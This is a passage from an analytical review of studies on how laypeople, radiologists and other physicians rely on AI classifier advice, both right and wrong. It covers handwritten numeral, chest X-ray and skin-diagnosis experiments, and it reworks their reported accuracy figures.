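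Participants in these experiments start with equal prior knowledge, but they differ greatly in how quickly they work out an abstract rule. Lage and colleagues excluded 59% of their recruits and Nofshin and colleagues 46%, mostly or entirely for failing practice questions or comprehension checks. Those who remained were good at learning invented rules, which is a different skill from knowing a domain.

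A more serious limit for research on decision support is how these studies define a right answer.

| Study | What participants do | What makes an answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Lage and colleagues | Work out or check a recommendation | The rules on the screen |
| Kuhl and colleagues | Choose plants that make a pack grow | The growth that the model predicts |
| Sixt and colleagues | Say which attributes matter to the classifier | How strongly each attribute affects the classifier |
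| Nofshin and colleagues | Diagnose aliens, judge risk scores or detect a forbidden trait | The decision rule that the explanation describes |
| Baer and colleagues | Predict a simulated AI's label | The AI's label, which always matches the true class |

None of these tasks requires participants to notice when the model is wrong about the world. In the Alien Zoo, the pack grows by whatever amount the model predicts, so the model cannot be wrong and the study cannot measure how often participants catch errors. The Two4Two classifier mislabeled 3.3% of its test images, but participants had no reason to look for these mistakes.

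This limit exists because masking is meant to remove the knowledge people would need to catch errors. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that finding errors is harder to study in a controlled setting, because every user would need similar knowledge of the domain.

### Kannada numerals

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, had people look for a classifier's actual errors in a domain they knew and in one they didn't. They recruited 96 native English speakers in the United States, Britain and Ireland through Prolific. Every participant judged both handwritten Arabic numerals (the ones used in English) and numerals from Kannada, a language of the Indian state of Karnataka. Because the same people did both parts, differences in pay, motivation or knowledge of AI can't explain the results, though they might in a comparison of experts with crowdworkers.

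The researchers trained a neural network separately on each script, and it was about 96% accurate on both. They chose 21 images per script, 12 that the network had labelled correctly and nine that it had mislabelled, and matched the two sets on a measure of visual similarity. Before each part, participants saw a standard image of every numeral in the task, with its meaning. They then saw each test image with the network's label and an explanation consisting of three similar training images. They rated how strongly they agreed with the label, from 1 to 5, and how helpful the explanation was.

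| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 99.7% | 90.1% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 77% | 43% |
| Mean agreement with wrong labels | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Mean helpfulness of examples beside wrong labels | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Mean time spent on wrong labels | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

A rating of 4 or 5 counts as acceptance, and 1 or 2 as rejection. Ford and Keane seem to have left out neutral ratings, so participants may have rejected fewer than 43% of all the wrong Kannada labels. The share of errors they caught could be lower still, because they didn't have to name the right numeral.

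Participants accepted more of the wrong labels when the numerals were unfamiliar, but fewer of the right ones, so they were worse at telling the two apart. Overall agreement doesn't show this. Excluding neutral ratings, participants accepted about 76% of the Kannada labels and 67% of the Arabic ones. Agreement in the income task was similarly higher among people who couldn't see the feature names (70.64% against 54.32%). But 43% of the labels in the numeral study were wrong. If only 4% had been wrong, as is normal for the network, the same rates of accepting right and wrong labels would give 89% agreement for Kannada and 97% for Arabic.

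If 4% of labels were wrong, somebody who accepted every label would be right 96% of the time. Participants' judgements of whether a label was right would be about 99% accurate for Arabic numerals and 88% for Kannada. Checking would therefore help only the people who knew the numerals, and would make the others less accurate than accepting every label. This calculation assumes that people would react to each label in the same way if errors were rare, which the study did not test.

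People missed most of the Kannada errors despite having examples. Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not help people identify errors in the unfamiliar script, but their design can't establish this because no group saw the labels without examples. An earlier series of studies by Kenny and colleagues, using Arabic numerals, included a group without explanations. It found that examples made wrong labels seem less wrong, although people still recognised them as errors.

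One possible reason is that the examples are the training images that the network treats as most similar to the new one, so they can look like evidence for a wrong label. A novice sees four similar shapes and can't tell, as a reader of the script can, that a stroke is in the wrong place. Similar cases did reduce overreliance in the later study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, where participants knew enough about incomes and professions to judge how far each comparison applied.

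The experiment compares two scripts, not two groups of people. Some of the Kannada images may be hard even for someone who reads Kannada, since a measure of visual similarity can't fully capture what a reader would find ambiguous. Running the same test with Kannada readers would separate the effect of not knowing the script from the effect of difficult images. The 77% for Arabic numerals is also a poor guide to how many errors professionals would catch. Almost every adult reads digits daily and can usually identify them, whereas radiologists may disagree about a faint shadow on a scan.

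### Taught knowledge and professional expertise

An invented task can show whether people can read an explanation, follow its rules and use it to predict the model's output. If a display confuses attentive people who have nothing else to think about, it will probably confuse some experts too, especially when the problem lies in the display, like the ambiguous highlights in Two4Two. If those people do well with a display, that is weaker evidence that it will suit experts, who may find it redundant or slow. An invented task can't show whether experts will catch a classifier's errors, because they catch them using knowledge that the task excludes.

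Researchers could try to teach this knowledge, but what people learn in a short session differs from professional expertise. Ford and Keane review research showing that much of expertise in reading images is perceptual and comes from long practice. In one study, trainee pathologists became steadily more efficient at finding the important details of an image over their residency. Fingerprint examiners outperform novices even when the images are noisy or appear only briefly, and seem to do so without analysing them step by step. Their advantage is also narrow, since in another experiment they were faster and more accurate than novices with fingerprints but performed like novices with upside-down faces.

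The participants shown Kannada numerals had seen a standard form of each one, which was enough for them to accept 90% of the correct labels. But they had not learned how far a numeral can vary before it becomes a different one, and a network that is 96% accurate is likely to make its errors on unusual examples near that boundary. A participant taught only typical cases can therefore pass a comprehension check and still lack the knowledge she needs to catch the classifier's errors.

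Teaching may work better where expertise consists of facts people can state. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns in which non-experts made investment decisions with a sometimes faulty AI assistant. Those who also read why certain factors matter made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and reported trusting it less. Such knowledge can thus make laypeople less willing to follow bad advice.

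Participants taught a task may still judge a system differently from experts. In a study by Nourani and colleagues, domain experts trusted a system more if they saw its correct answers before its errors than if they saw the errors first. The order made no difference to novices, who overestimated the system's accuracy even after seeing several mistakes.

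## Chest X-rays read by radiologists and by other physicians

Researchers can't assign professional training at random, but they can give the same cases to professionals with different amounts of it. Chest X-rays suit this purpose because radiologists have years of specialised training in reading them, while physicians in internal and emergency medicine have much less. These physicians still read X-rays often, especially at night and at weekends when no radiologist is available.

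In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency medicine physicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Both groups are doctors, so the comparison shows what specialist training adds to a medical education.

### Eight cases with right and wrong advice

Each physician read eight cases online, in a session planned to last 10 to 15 minutes. Each case included an X-ray, a short patient history, and advice consisting of written findings and a diagnosis. Physicians could enlarge and adjust the image as they would at work. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two, chosen at random for each person. Some physicians were told that the advice came from "CHEST-AI", a well-trained model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both groups were told that the adviser performed as well as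 experts in the field.

Human experts, not a model, wrote all of the advice, and they supported each wrong diagnosis with plausible findings. The results therefore don't depend on a now-obsolete model, but they may not apply to the errors of a real classifier, which can be stranger and sometimes easier to spot.

Physicians could agree with the suggested diagnosis, agree with a slight modification, or disagree and name another. Gaube and colleagues counted any disagreement with wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, so the share of wrong advice that physicians rejected is an upper limit on how often they caught the error.

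The paper reports that the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was 40.10 percentage points for radiologists and 37.53 for the other physicians. It also reports the share of physicians who rejected both pieces of wrong advice and the share who rejected neither. The first four rows of this table come from counts reconstructed from these figures. For example, 39 radiologists rejected both, 61 rejected one and 38 rejected neither, for a total of 139 rejections in 276 cases.

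| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 90.5% | 75.3% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| Diagnoses counted as correct | 80.4% | 65.9% |
| All advice accepted, right or wrong | 80.3% | 72.0% |
| Fall in quality rating when advice was wrong (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Fall in quality rating when the label said AI | 0.53 | 0.22 (not significant) |

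Radiologists did better than other physicians with both right and wrong advice. Ford and Keane's lay participants likewise did better with both right and wrong labels in the script they knew. But radiologists still accepted half of the wrong diagnoses, even though they are trained to read chest X-rays.

The radiologists rated advice lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI, but the source label had no significant effect on either group's accuracy. Radiologists also accepted more of the advice overall than the other physicians. Their quality ratings alone might therefore have led a researcher to conclude wrongly that radiologists would make less use of an AI.

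Anyone who accepted every diagnosis in this experiment would have been right 75% of the time. The radiologists did better than that by checking the advice, but the other physicians did worse. If the rates in the table stayed the same, radiologists would be more accurate accepting all the advice once it was right more than about 84% of the time. For the other physicians, the threshold is about 60%.

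No group read the X-rays without advice, and nobody gave an answer before seeing the advice, so some physicians who accepted wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. Such mistakes were likely in some cases because the abnormality lay in a known blind spot, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. In two of these cases, physicians were much less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice.

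Gaube and colleagues also classified individual physicians by their responses to two pieces of wrong advice. They called those who rejected neither susceptible (28% of radiologists and 42% of the others) and those who rejected both critical (28% of radiologists and 17% of the others). Two cases per person are too few to support these labels. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of rejecting each wrong diagnosis, 25% would reject both and 25% would reject neither. A similar calculation for the other physicians gives 14% rejecting both and 39% rejecting neither. The actual shares are only slightly higher, so most of the apparent difference between individuals could be chance. That would also explain why none of the characteristics the team measured, including years of practice and attitude to AI, predicted who was susceptible.

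### Arrows beside correct advice

Two years after collecting those data, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of explaining the advice in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They showed the same set of cases to 106 radiologists and 117 internal or emergency medicine physicians. On half of the X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that had led to the diagnosis. All of the advice was correct this time. The analysis covers six cases, because one X-ray was normal and had nothing to point at, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

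The arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among the internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.41 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). Only the first increase is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the arrows helped the internal and emergency physicians more than the radiologists. The two estimates differ by 2.25 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points, based on a rough calculation from the p-values. Radiologists also had little room to improve. They were right in 94.6% of cases when they saw arrows and believed the advice came from an AI, compared with 86.8% for the other physicians. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help radiologists substantially too.

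Because the advice was never wrong, accuracy in this experiment is the rate at which physicians accepted it. A physician who agreed with everything without opening an image would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped physicians see the abnormality, or they may have made the advice more persuasive. Either effect would raise the score, but the two could have opposite effects on how often physicians catch wrong advice. An arrow pointing to healthy tissue might reveal that the advice is wrong, or it might lead a physician to see a shadow that isn't there.

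Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice because they wanted to test an ideal system. They also worried that, with only eight cases, a few errors would make the adviser look incompetent. They expected that these participants would also have failed to reject wrong advice, because the participants accepted correct advice about as often as those in the earlier experiment. This doesn't follow, because people who accept most correct advice can still differ in how much wrong advice they reject.

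The importance of the missing rate at which physicians reject wrong advice depends on the system's accuracy. If the less specialised physicians would reject 37.8% of wrong advice without the arrows, as in 2021, and the system is right more than about 87% of the time, the 5.66-point gain on right advice would outweigh the loss even if the arrows stopped them from catching any errors. Below 87%, the arrows could make these physicians less accurate overall. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, although missing a collapsed lung is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

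In the second experiment, the radiologists no longer had a lower opinion of AI advice, possibly because the AI never made a mistake this time. They were slightly more confident in their diagnoses when they thought an AI agreed with them. For correct advice without arrows, participants rated the supposed AI 4.96 when it was wrong in other cases and 5.28 when it was always right. They rated the supposed radiologist 5.28 and 5.26 in the same two conditions. Participants therefore seem to have held errors against the AI but not against the human, although the two samples also took part two years apart.

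### Differences among radiologists

Both experiments treat radiologists as a single group of experts. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined how much radiologists differ in how they benefit from a classifier. The team, from Harvard, MIT and Stanford, used data from an experiment with 140 radiologists, 324 patient cases and a working model.

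The radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that a patient had each of 15 findings, such as pneumonia or a rib fracture. They saw the model's probabilities for some cases but not for others. Yu and colleagues measured a radiologist's error as the distance between her estimate and a reference probability, and the effect of AI on her as how much that error fell when she saw the model's probabilities.

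The effects of AI help on radiologists' errors ranged from an improvement of 1.44 points to a deterioration of 1.30. Without help, their errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse. Pranav Rajpurkar, who helped lead the research, concluded in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* that developers should not plan for the average radiologist.

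Some of this spread is measurement error, because each radiologist read a limited number of cases. Yu and colleagues corrected for it by moving each radiologist's estimate towards the average. After this, the half of the radiologists who benefited most improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36. The gap of 0.83 points between the two halves is how much a perfect predictor could have explained.

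Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools, which a hospital might use as predictors, explained almost none of the variation in improvement. When the team combined all three, the group predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the group predicted to gain less improved by 0.09. With margins of error of about 0.3 for each group, the true difference could be moderate but not close to 0.83.

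Unaided skill was no better at predicting how much radiologists benefited from the AI. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, the relationship was not statistically significant. Measuring both on the same cases would have suggested that each extra point of unaided error brought 0.36 points of extra benefit. That method makes weak performers appear to gain the most, because a radiologist who happens to misjudge a case without help will probably do better on it the next time, even if the AI contributes nothing. Any study that sorts its participants by unaided score and then reports that the weakest gained most may contain the same mistake.

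The size of the model's error mattered far more than the radiologist's background. When the model's probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' errors fell by 0.68 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their errors rose by 16.8 points. Errors that large were rare, with 371 judgements compared with more than 176,000 in the most accurate range, but in those cases radiologists followed a real model's mistakes, as others had followed scripted ones. The display contained only probabilities, so this experiment can't show whether an explanation would have helped them avoid this.

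These results make expertise less useful for predicting who will benefit from a classifier, but it still predicts who will be accurate when using one. Radiologists who had lower errors on their own also had lower errors with AI. In the 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists with more years of practice were more accurate with advice. A hospital can therefore expect its best readers to stay the best when they use a classifier, even if it doesn't know which of them the classifier will help.

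The variation is also a problem for small expert studies. If the individual effects roughly follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.83 points between the upper and lower halves implies a standard deviation of about 0.5, while the average effect across all the radiologists was less than 0.1. A team that tested ten radiologists could easily find that the classifier hurts them, and another team could find that it helps, because they recruited different people. A study of real experts can still lack external validity if the sample is too small to represent them.

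Later evidence on junior and senior readers is mixed. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, a 2023 experiment, radiologists included the right diagnosis in their top three in 75.4% of cases without AI assistance and 78.3% with it. The overall gain was not statistically significant, and the least experienced radiologists gained the most. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, found no significant improvement from AI assistance for either junior or senior radiologists reading layered X-rays of the breast.

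Another paper from the same year, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, found that junior clinicians using AI performed worse than senior clinicians using it, after adjusting for scan type. The difference was not significant without that adjustment. This comparison measures accuracy with AI rather than improvement from using it, so it is consistent with Yu and colleagues' findings.

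### Whether experts discount good advice or bad advice

Many researchers expect experts to give advice less weight than other people do. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, cite several older experiments that support this. Logg and colleagues (2019) found that professional national security forecasters gave an algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. Bayer and colleagues (2022) found that more expert chess players trusted a decision-support system less and were less likely to follow it.

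The forecasters must have discounted good advice, because discounting it made them less accurate. The chess result is harder to interpret, because a strong player who rejects more recommendations may be ignoring better moves or avoiding bad ones.

In a study by Jussupow and colleagues (2021), experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more likely to accept wrong advice. This suggests that experts discount both right and wrong advice. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rejected more wrong advice than other physicians did, but they also accepted more right advice.

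The order of events may explain the difference. Jussupow's radiologists had already formed a diagnosis when the advice contradicted it. The radiologists in the later comparison saw the advice together with the X-ray, so they had no earlier diagnosis to defend. Gaube and colleagues cite research showing that people often give advice less weight than their own judgement, and suggest that giving AI advice only on request might reduce overreliance. If experts discount correct advice mainly after they have settled on a diagnosis, giving it only on request could also increase underreliance.

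Confidence may matter more than knowledge. Wolczynski and colleagues tested 455 people from Prolific on personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each question had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose one, read advice written by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and could then change their answer. The researchers counted 115 participants as experts because they rated their own financial skills highly, and did not require any professional experience.

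The advice always recommended a good option. On the last two questions, the self-rated experts who had received advice on every question switched to the recommended option in 38.2% of cases, compared with 73.4% for everyone else. Some refusals were harmless because the person had already chosen one good option and the advice recommended the other. But in the later part of the session, when the self-rated experts' first answer was wrong, they accepted the advice in only 41.4% of cases.

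People's opinion of their own skill explained how they responded to the two versions of the system, but their actual accuracy on the questions did not. Laypeople who feel competent can therefore discount advice in the way that researchers have attributed to professional expertise. This helps explain why studies of experts have had conflicting results. Experts are usually confident too, and their confidence may lead them to dismiss correct advice that their knowledge helps them recognise.

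Fatigue may also contribute. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues in which radiologists in two of three hospital departments stopped using an AI's output because reconciling it with their own views was too demanding. To test a remedy, Wolczynski and colleagues gave half of their participants a system that withheld advice on two of the first six questions. On the last two questions, self-rated experts using this system accepted 53.3% of the advice, compared with 38.2% for self-rated experts in the other half. Among the remaining participants, acceptance was 68.1% with this system and 73.4% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

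A test on laypeople alone might therefore lead a designer to reject a feature that helps confident users. But reduced mental effort accounted for only about 2.3 of the 15 points gained by the self-rated experts, so most of the gain remains unexplained. Since the advice was never wrong, the experiment can't show whether withholding some of it would make confident people less likely to catch errors.

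### When a physician's check makes the result worse

Rejecting correct advice does more harm as models become more accurate. The radiologists in the 2021 experiment rejected 9.5% of the correct advice. If they did the same with a model that was right more than about 91% of the time, their decisions would be less accurate than the model's even if they caught all its errors. They might reject less correct advice once they learned how accurate the model was.

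Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and three co-authors make a similar argument about medicine in general in an August 2026 opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They claim that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians using AI in five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing tests, and that humans who step in to correct its errors will probably make that care worse.

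Their case rests partly on experts' aversion to algorithms. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of the article for clinicians, they report this aversion in 75% of studies on algorithmic advice and find it strongest among people with high expertise. This figure can mislead, because an expert's aversion to advice affects accuracy only if it changes her decisions. The radiologists who rated AI advice lower still followed it just as often.

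Emanuel and his co-authors also cite an experiment in which GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it scored 76%. The physicians failed to benefit from much of what the model could do. They may have rejected its best answers, or they may have described the cases poorly and received worse ones. A classifier that displays a label beside every X-ray avoids the second problem.

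Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception to their argument for radiology, where they think physicians and AI still work best together because AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians. This fits the meta-analysis described earlier, in which humans and AI together did better than either alone when the human alone outperformed the AI. Even so, the evidence from chest X-rays shows that a radiologist's check is imperfect, and that evidence came mostly from radiologists working without the pressure of a full day's caseload.

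Critics dispute whether the tests resemble medical practice. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, insisted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians must stay involved. Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in healthcare, agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when someone has already selected the relevant facts, but argues that patients often don't know which facts matter. He also thinks the JAMA article neglects what physicians contribute beyond choosing a diagnosis and a treatment (*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, 2026).

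Emanuel and Baker-Butler, one of his co-authors, replied with a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients online and recommended treatments. The physicians who then saw the patients had access to the AI's recommendations but made worse ones themselves. The study answers the objection that AI succeeds only on tidy written cases. It is weaker evidence that experts discount good advice, because the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations.

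## Skin diagnosis by the public and by primary care physicians

All the participants in the X-ray experiments were doctors. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used photographs of skin to compare 153 primary care physicians with 623 members of the public who had no medical training. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

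In the study, laypeople tended to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, especially when a language model explained the answer. Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and they did best when the AI gave a prediction without an explanation. But the two groups did different tasks, which can account for much of the difference.

### Two tasks and four displays

Each layperson classified 12 photographs as showing either melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Beforehand, participants read about the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs such as asymmetry and irregular borders, and practised on two examples. The model's label was right for ten of the 12 images (83.3%), close to its accuracy in testing.

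The physicians had a much harder task because they had to enter up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs without knowing which diseases would appear. Ten of the images each showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. The researchers chose the images so that the model's labels were right about 79% of the time, but in testing its balanced accuracy on the main conditions was 47.8%.

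All participants saw the model's label and its confidence. Depending on their group, some saw nothing else, while others also saw a heat map, three similar images with the same label, or a short text. The language model GPT-4V wrote the text, giving reasons for the classifier's label whether it was right or wrong. For laypeople, the researchers told it to follow the ABCDE rule, the checklist these participants had just learned. For physicians, it wrote for a medical reader with basic knowledge of dermatology.

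Participants also differed in when they saw the AI's answer. Some judged each image without the AI and then again with it. Others saw the AI's answer from the start and then reconsidered the image with that answer hidden. Only the first group gave an answer before seeing the AI's, so the changes in accuracy in this table come from them.

| Display | Laypeople, label right | Laypeople, label wrong | Laypeople, all images | Physicians, leading diagnosis | Physicians, any of three diagnoses |
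|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| With text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 | +36.9 |

All figures are percentage points.

### Laypeople and persuasive text

Laypeople were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% of the time with the AI. Almost all of the improvement came from ordinary moles, on which accuracy rose by 11.1 points, so people raised fewer false alarms. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which was not significant.

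The text increased both the benefit of correct labels and the harm of wrong ones. The gap between the two effects was 34.5 points with text and 23.2 points with the label alone (p = 0.032). This is the best evidence that text makes laypeople more deferential, but it is not strong, because neither the benefit nor the harm, taken separately, was significantly larger than with the label alone. The text also did not differ significantly from the heat map or similar images.

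Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the label was right, low-quality text still raised laypeople's accuracy by roughly 10 points more than low-quality heat maps or similar images did. Xu and colleagues also describe a dysplastic nevus (an unusual-looking but benign mole) that the classifier labelled as melanoma. The text pointed out that the two halves of the mole did not match, which a reader who knew only the checklist would have found convincing.

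On average, the text was the most useful display for laypeople. If all mistakes were equally serious, then on these figures it would beat the bare label whenever the model was right more than about 58% of the time. Anyone who accepted every label would have scored 83.3%, so laypeople followed the model too little to get its full benefit.

### Why physicians had little to lose

The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without the AI and 33.0% with it. Their three diagnoses included the right disease in 16.1% of cases without the AI and 59.6% with it. When the AI's label was wrong, the accuracy of their leading diagnosis stayed within about 2 points of its unaided level, whichever display they saw.

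In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes this as clinicians catching the AI's errors. But wrong advice can lower accuracy only where people would otherwise have been right. Laypeople's accuracy could fall by up to 70 points. If the physicians did as well on these cases as on the others, their accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 points, so it could not have fallen by 21 points, as it did for laypeople who read the text.

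The number of relevant answers was also very small. If half of the physicians judged each case before seeing the advice, and each saw an average of 2.5 wrong labels, they made about 190 decisions with wrong advice. At 11.5% accuracy, about 22 of their initial answers would have been right and could have been changed to wrong ones, or five or six for each display.

A comparison of how readily people changed their answers is more informative. Averaged across the four displays, laypeople gained 10.6 points when the label was right and lost 17.0 when it was wrong. If they were right 69.7% of the time on both kinds of image, they corrected about 35% of their wrong answers after right advice and gave up about 24% of their right answers after wrong advice. Applying the same percentages to the physicians' starting accuracy gives this result:

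| | Physicians, if they changed answers as readily as laypeople | Physicians, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | +31 points | About +27 points |
| Label wrong | −3 points | Within about 2 points of zero |

The two columns are close, so physicians who deferred as readily as laypeople would have looked almost as resilient as the real physicians. This remains true if laypeople found the images with wrong labels harder. If laypeople were right on only half of those images, the predicted loss for physicians would be about 4 points.

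Accuracy also fails to reflect some cases in which physicians followed bad advice. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has deferred to it, but her accuracy stays the same. This can't happen in a task with two labels, because only one of them is wrong.

The researchers' measure of deference has a related problem. Participants counted as deferential if they gave no right answers on the images that the model got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of meeting this definition, and a layperson who ignored the AI would have about a 9% chance. It is also unsurprising that deferential participants had lower unaided accuracy, because people who know less will get more of these images wrong with or without the AI.

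### Comparisons that keep the task the same

Because the two tasks were not directly comparable, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037), and 7.3 points lower among participants who said they knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005). These results suggest that people with more expertise are more often right when the model is wrong. They don't establish that physicians were more sceptical of the AI, because of how the researchers defined deference.

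Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, claims that this resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". But in the detailed results, participants with 10 to 20 years of experience were less often deferential than those with one to three years, while those with more than 20 years did not differ significantly from the one-to-three-year group. Scores on three short reasoning puzzles with no medical content also predicted deference. The tables include physicians under 18, so at least one participant must have given a wrong age or occupation.

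Giving clinicians the mole task also removes the difference in tasks. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda and colleagues (2023) asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from nevi in magnified images. The clinicians worked first without AI, then with its label, and finally with the label and an explanation that combined text with marked regions of the image. Chanda and colleagues reported that the explanation increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. Explanations can therefore influence experts too, although practice may have contributed because the order was fixed.

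### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Xu told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's reasons against her training, while a layperson uses the same reasons to form an opinion. Some of the data support this. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.08 without the AI to 0.49 with text, which suggests that physicians used the text to judge how far to trust their own answers. For laypeople who received wrong labels, the text weakened the link between confidence and accuracy.

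However, in 84% of cases the right disease was not among the physicians' three suggestions, so comparing the AI's answer with their own would often have led them to reject good advice. They may instead have recognised the right disease once the AI named it. That would explain how the name alone could help them so much, and why adding reasons might help little.

If Xu's explanation is right and an existing diagnosis protects physicians, they should defer more when they see the AI's answer before forming their own. Among physicians who received text, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Adjusting for physicians' characteristics reduced the difference to 12 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.150).

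The evidence is stronger for laypeople than for physicians. Among laypeople, the deferential share was 7 to 10 points higher when the AI came first, depending on the display. Xu and colleagues tested each display separately and found no significant difference, but all four differences were in the same direction. Roughly combining them gives a difference of 9 points (p ≈ 0.001). The same calculation for physicians gives 8 points (p ≈ 0.09).

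The result for laypeople doesn't fit the explanation well. If they form their opinions from the AI's reasons, judging the mole first should make little difference. Even a layperson with a few minutes of training seems to form a view that gives her some protection.

Whether participants saw the advice first made almost no difference to final accuracy in either group. With these models, the benefit of deferring more to correct labels roughly cancelled out the harm of deferring more to wrong ones. But in one study from the review by Jackson and colleagues, clinicians did better when they saw the advice first.

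### What the contrast supports

The evidence that text makes laypeople more deferential doesn't depend on the physicians, so the difference between the two groups' tasks doesn't weaken it. The physicians also clearly gained a lot from mostly accurate labels. But the experiment does not establish that physicians resist wrong advice better than laypeople do.

The results also do not establish that physicians do best with the label alone. The accuracy of their leading diagnosis improved by 8.1 points less with text than with the label alone, but the confidence interval runs from 20.7 points less to 4.4 points more. When all three of their diagnoses count, physicians did best with the heat map.

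Text explanations may have opposite effects on laypeople and physicians, so lay results may not apply to experts. Compared with the label alone, text increased laypeople's improvement by 2.9 points and reduced physicians' by 8.1 points. A rough test of the difference between the groups gives p ≈ 0.10. This is a reason to test a text explanation on physicians before giving it to them, but it doesn't prove that the explanation would hurt their performance.

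### Dermatologists and primary care physicians on the same images

An earlier experiment offers better evidence on resistance to wrong advice. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) gave specialists and generalists the same task. The main analysis covers 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians, who typed up to three diagnoses for each photograph. If the model's suggestion differed from their diagnoses, they could ignore it, add it to their list or put it first. They then learned the right answer.

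Some physicians used a real model that was right 47% of the time. Others used a version that was right 84% of the time because the researchers had corrected some of its errors. The accuracy figures in this table are for the eight main diseases.

| | Dermatologists | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis right, without AI | 27% | 13% |
| Leading diagnosis right, with the 47% model | 36% | 22% |
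| Right disease anywhere on the list, without AI | 37% | 17% |
| Right disease anywhere on the list, with the 47% model | 60% | 47% |
| Change in accuracy of leading diagnosis after wrong suggestions | −1.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Wrong suggestion put first when all their own diagnoses were wrong | 10% | 14% |

Dermatologists and primary care physicians each gained 9 percentage points in the accuracy of their leading diagnosis, so specialist training had no visible effect on the gain. Primary care physicians using the 84%-accurate model were 4 points more accurate than dermatologists working alone. In the later experiment, primary care physicians improved by a similar amount with labels that were right 79% of the time.

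After a wrong suggestion, both dermatologists and primary care physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis in fewer than 2% of cases. If their unaided accuracy was the same on these images as on the rest, dermatologists gave up at most about 7% of their correct answers, and primary care physicians at most about 15%. The estimate for laypeople in the mole task was 24%. Physicians may therefore be more resistant to wrong advice, but their task could explain some of the difference. The physicians could add a suggestion to their list without giving up their own diagnosis, and feedback after every image let them learn how often the model was wrong.

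The last row of the table shows a kind of deference that accuracy does not measure. Some physicians who had no right answer of their own adopted the model's wrong one. Dermatologists did so less often than primary care physicians, but Groh and colleagues do not report a test of this difference.

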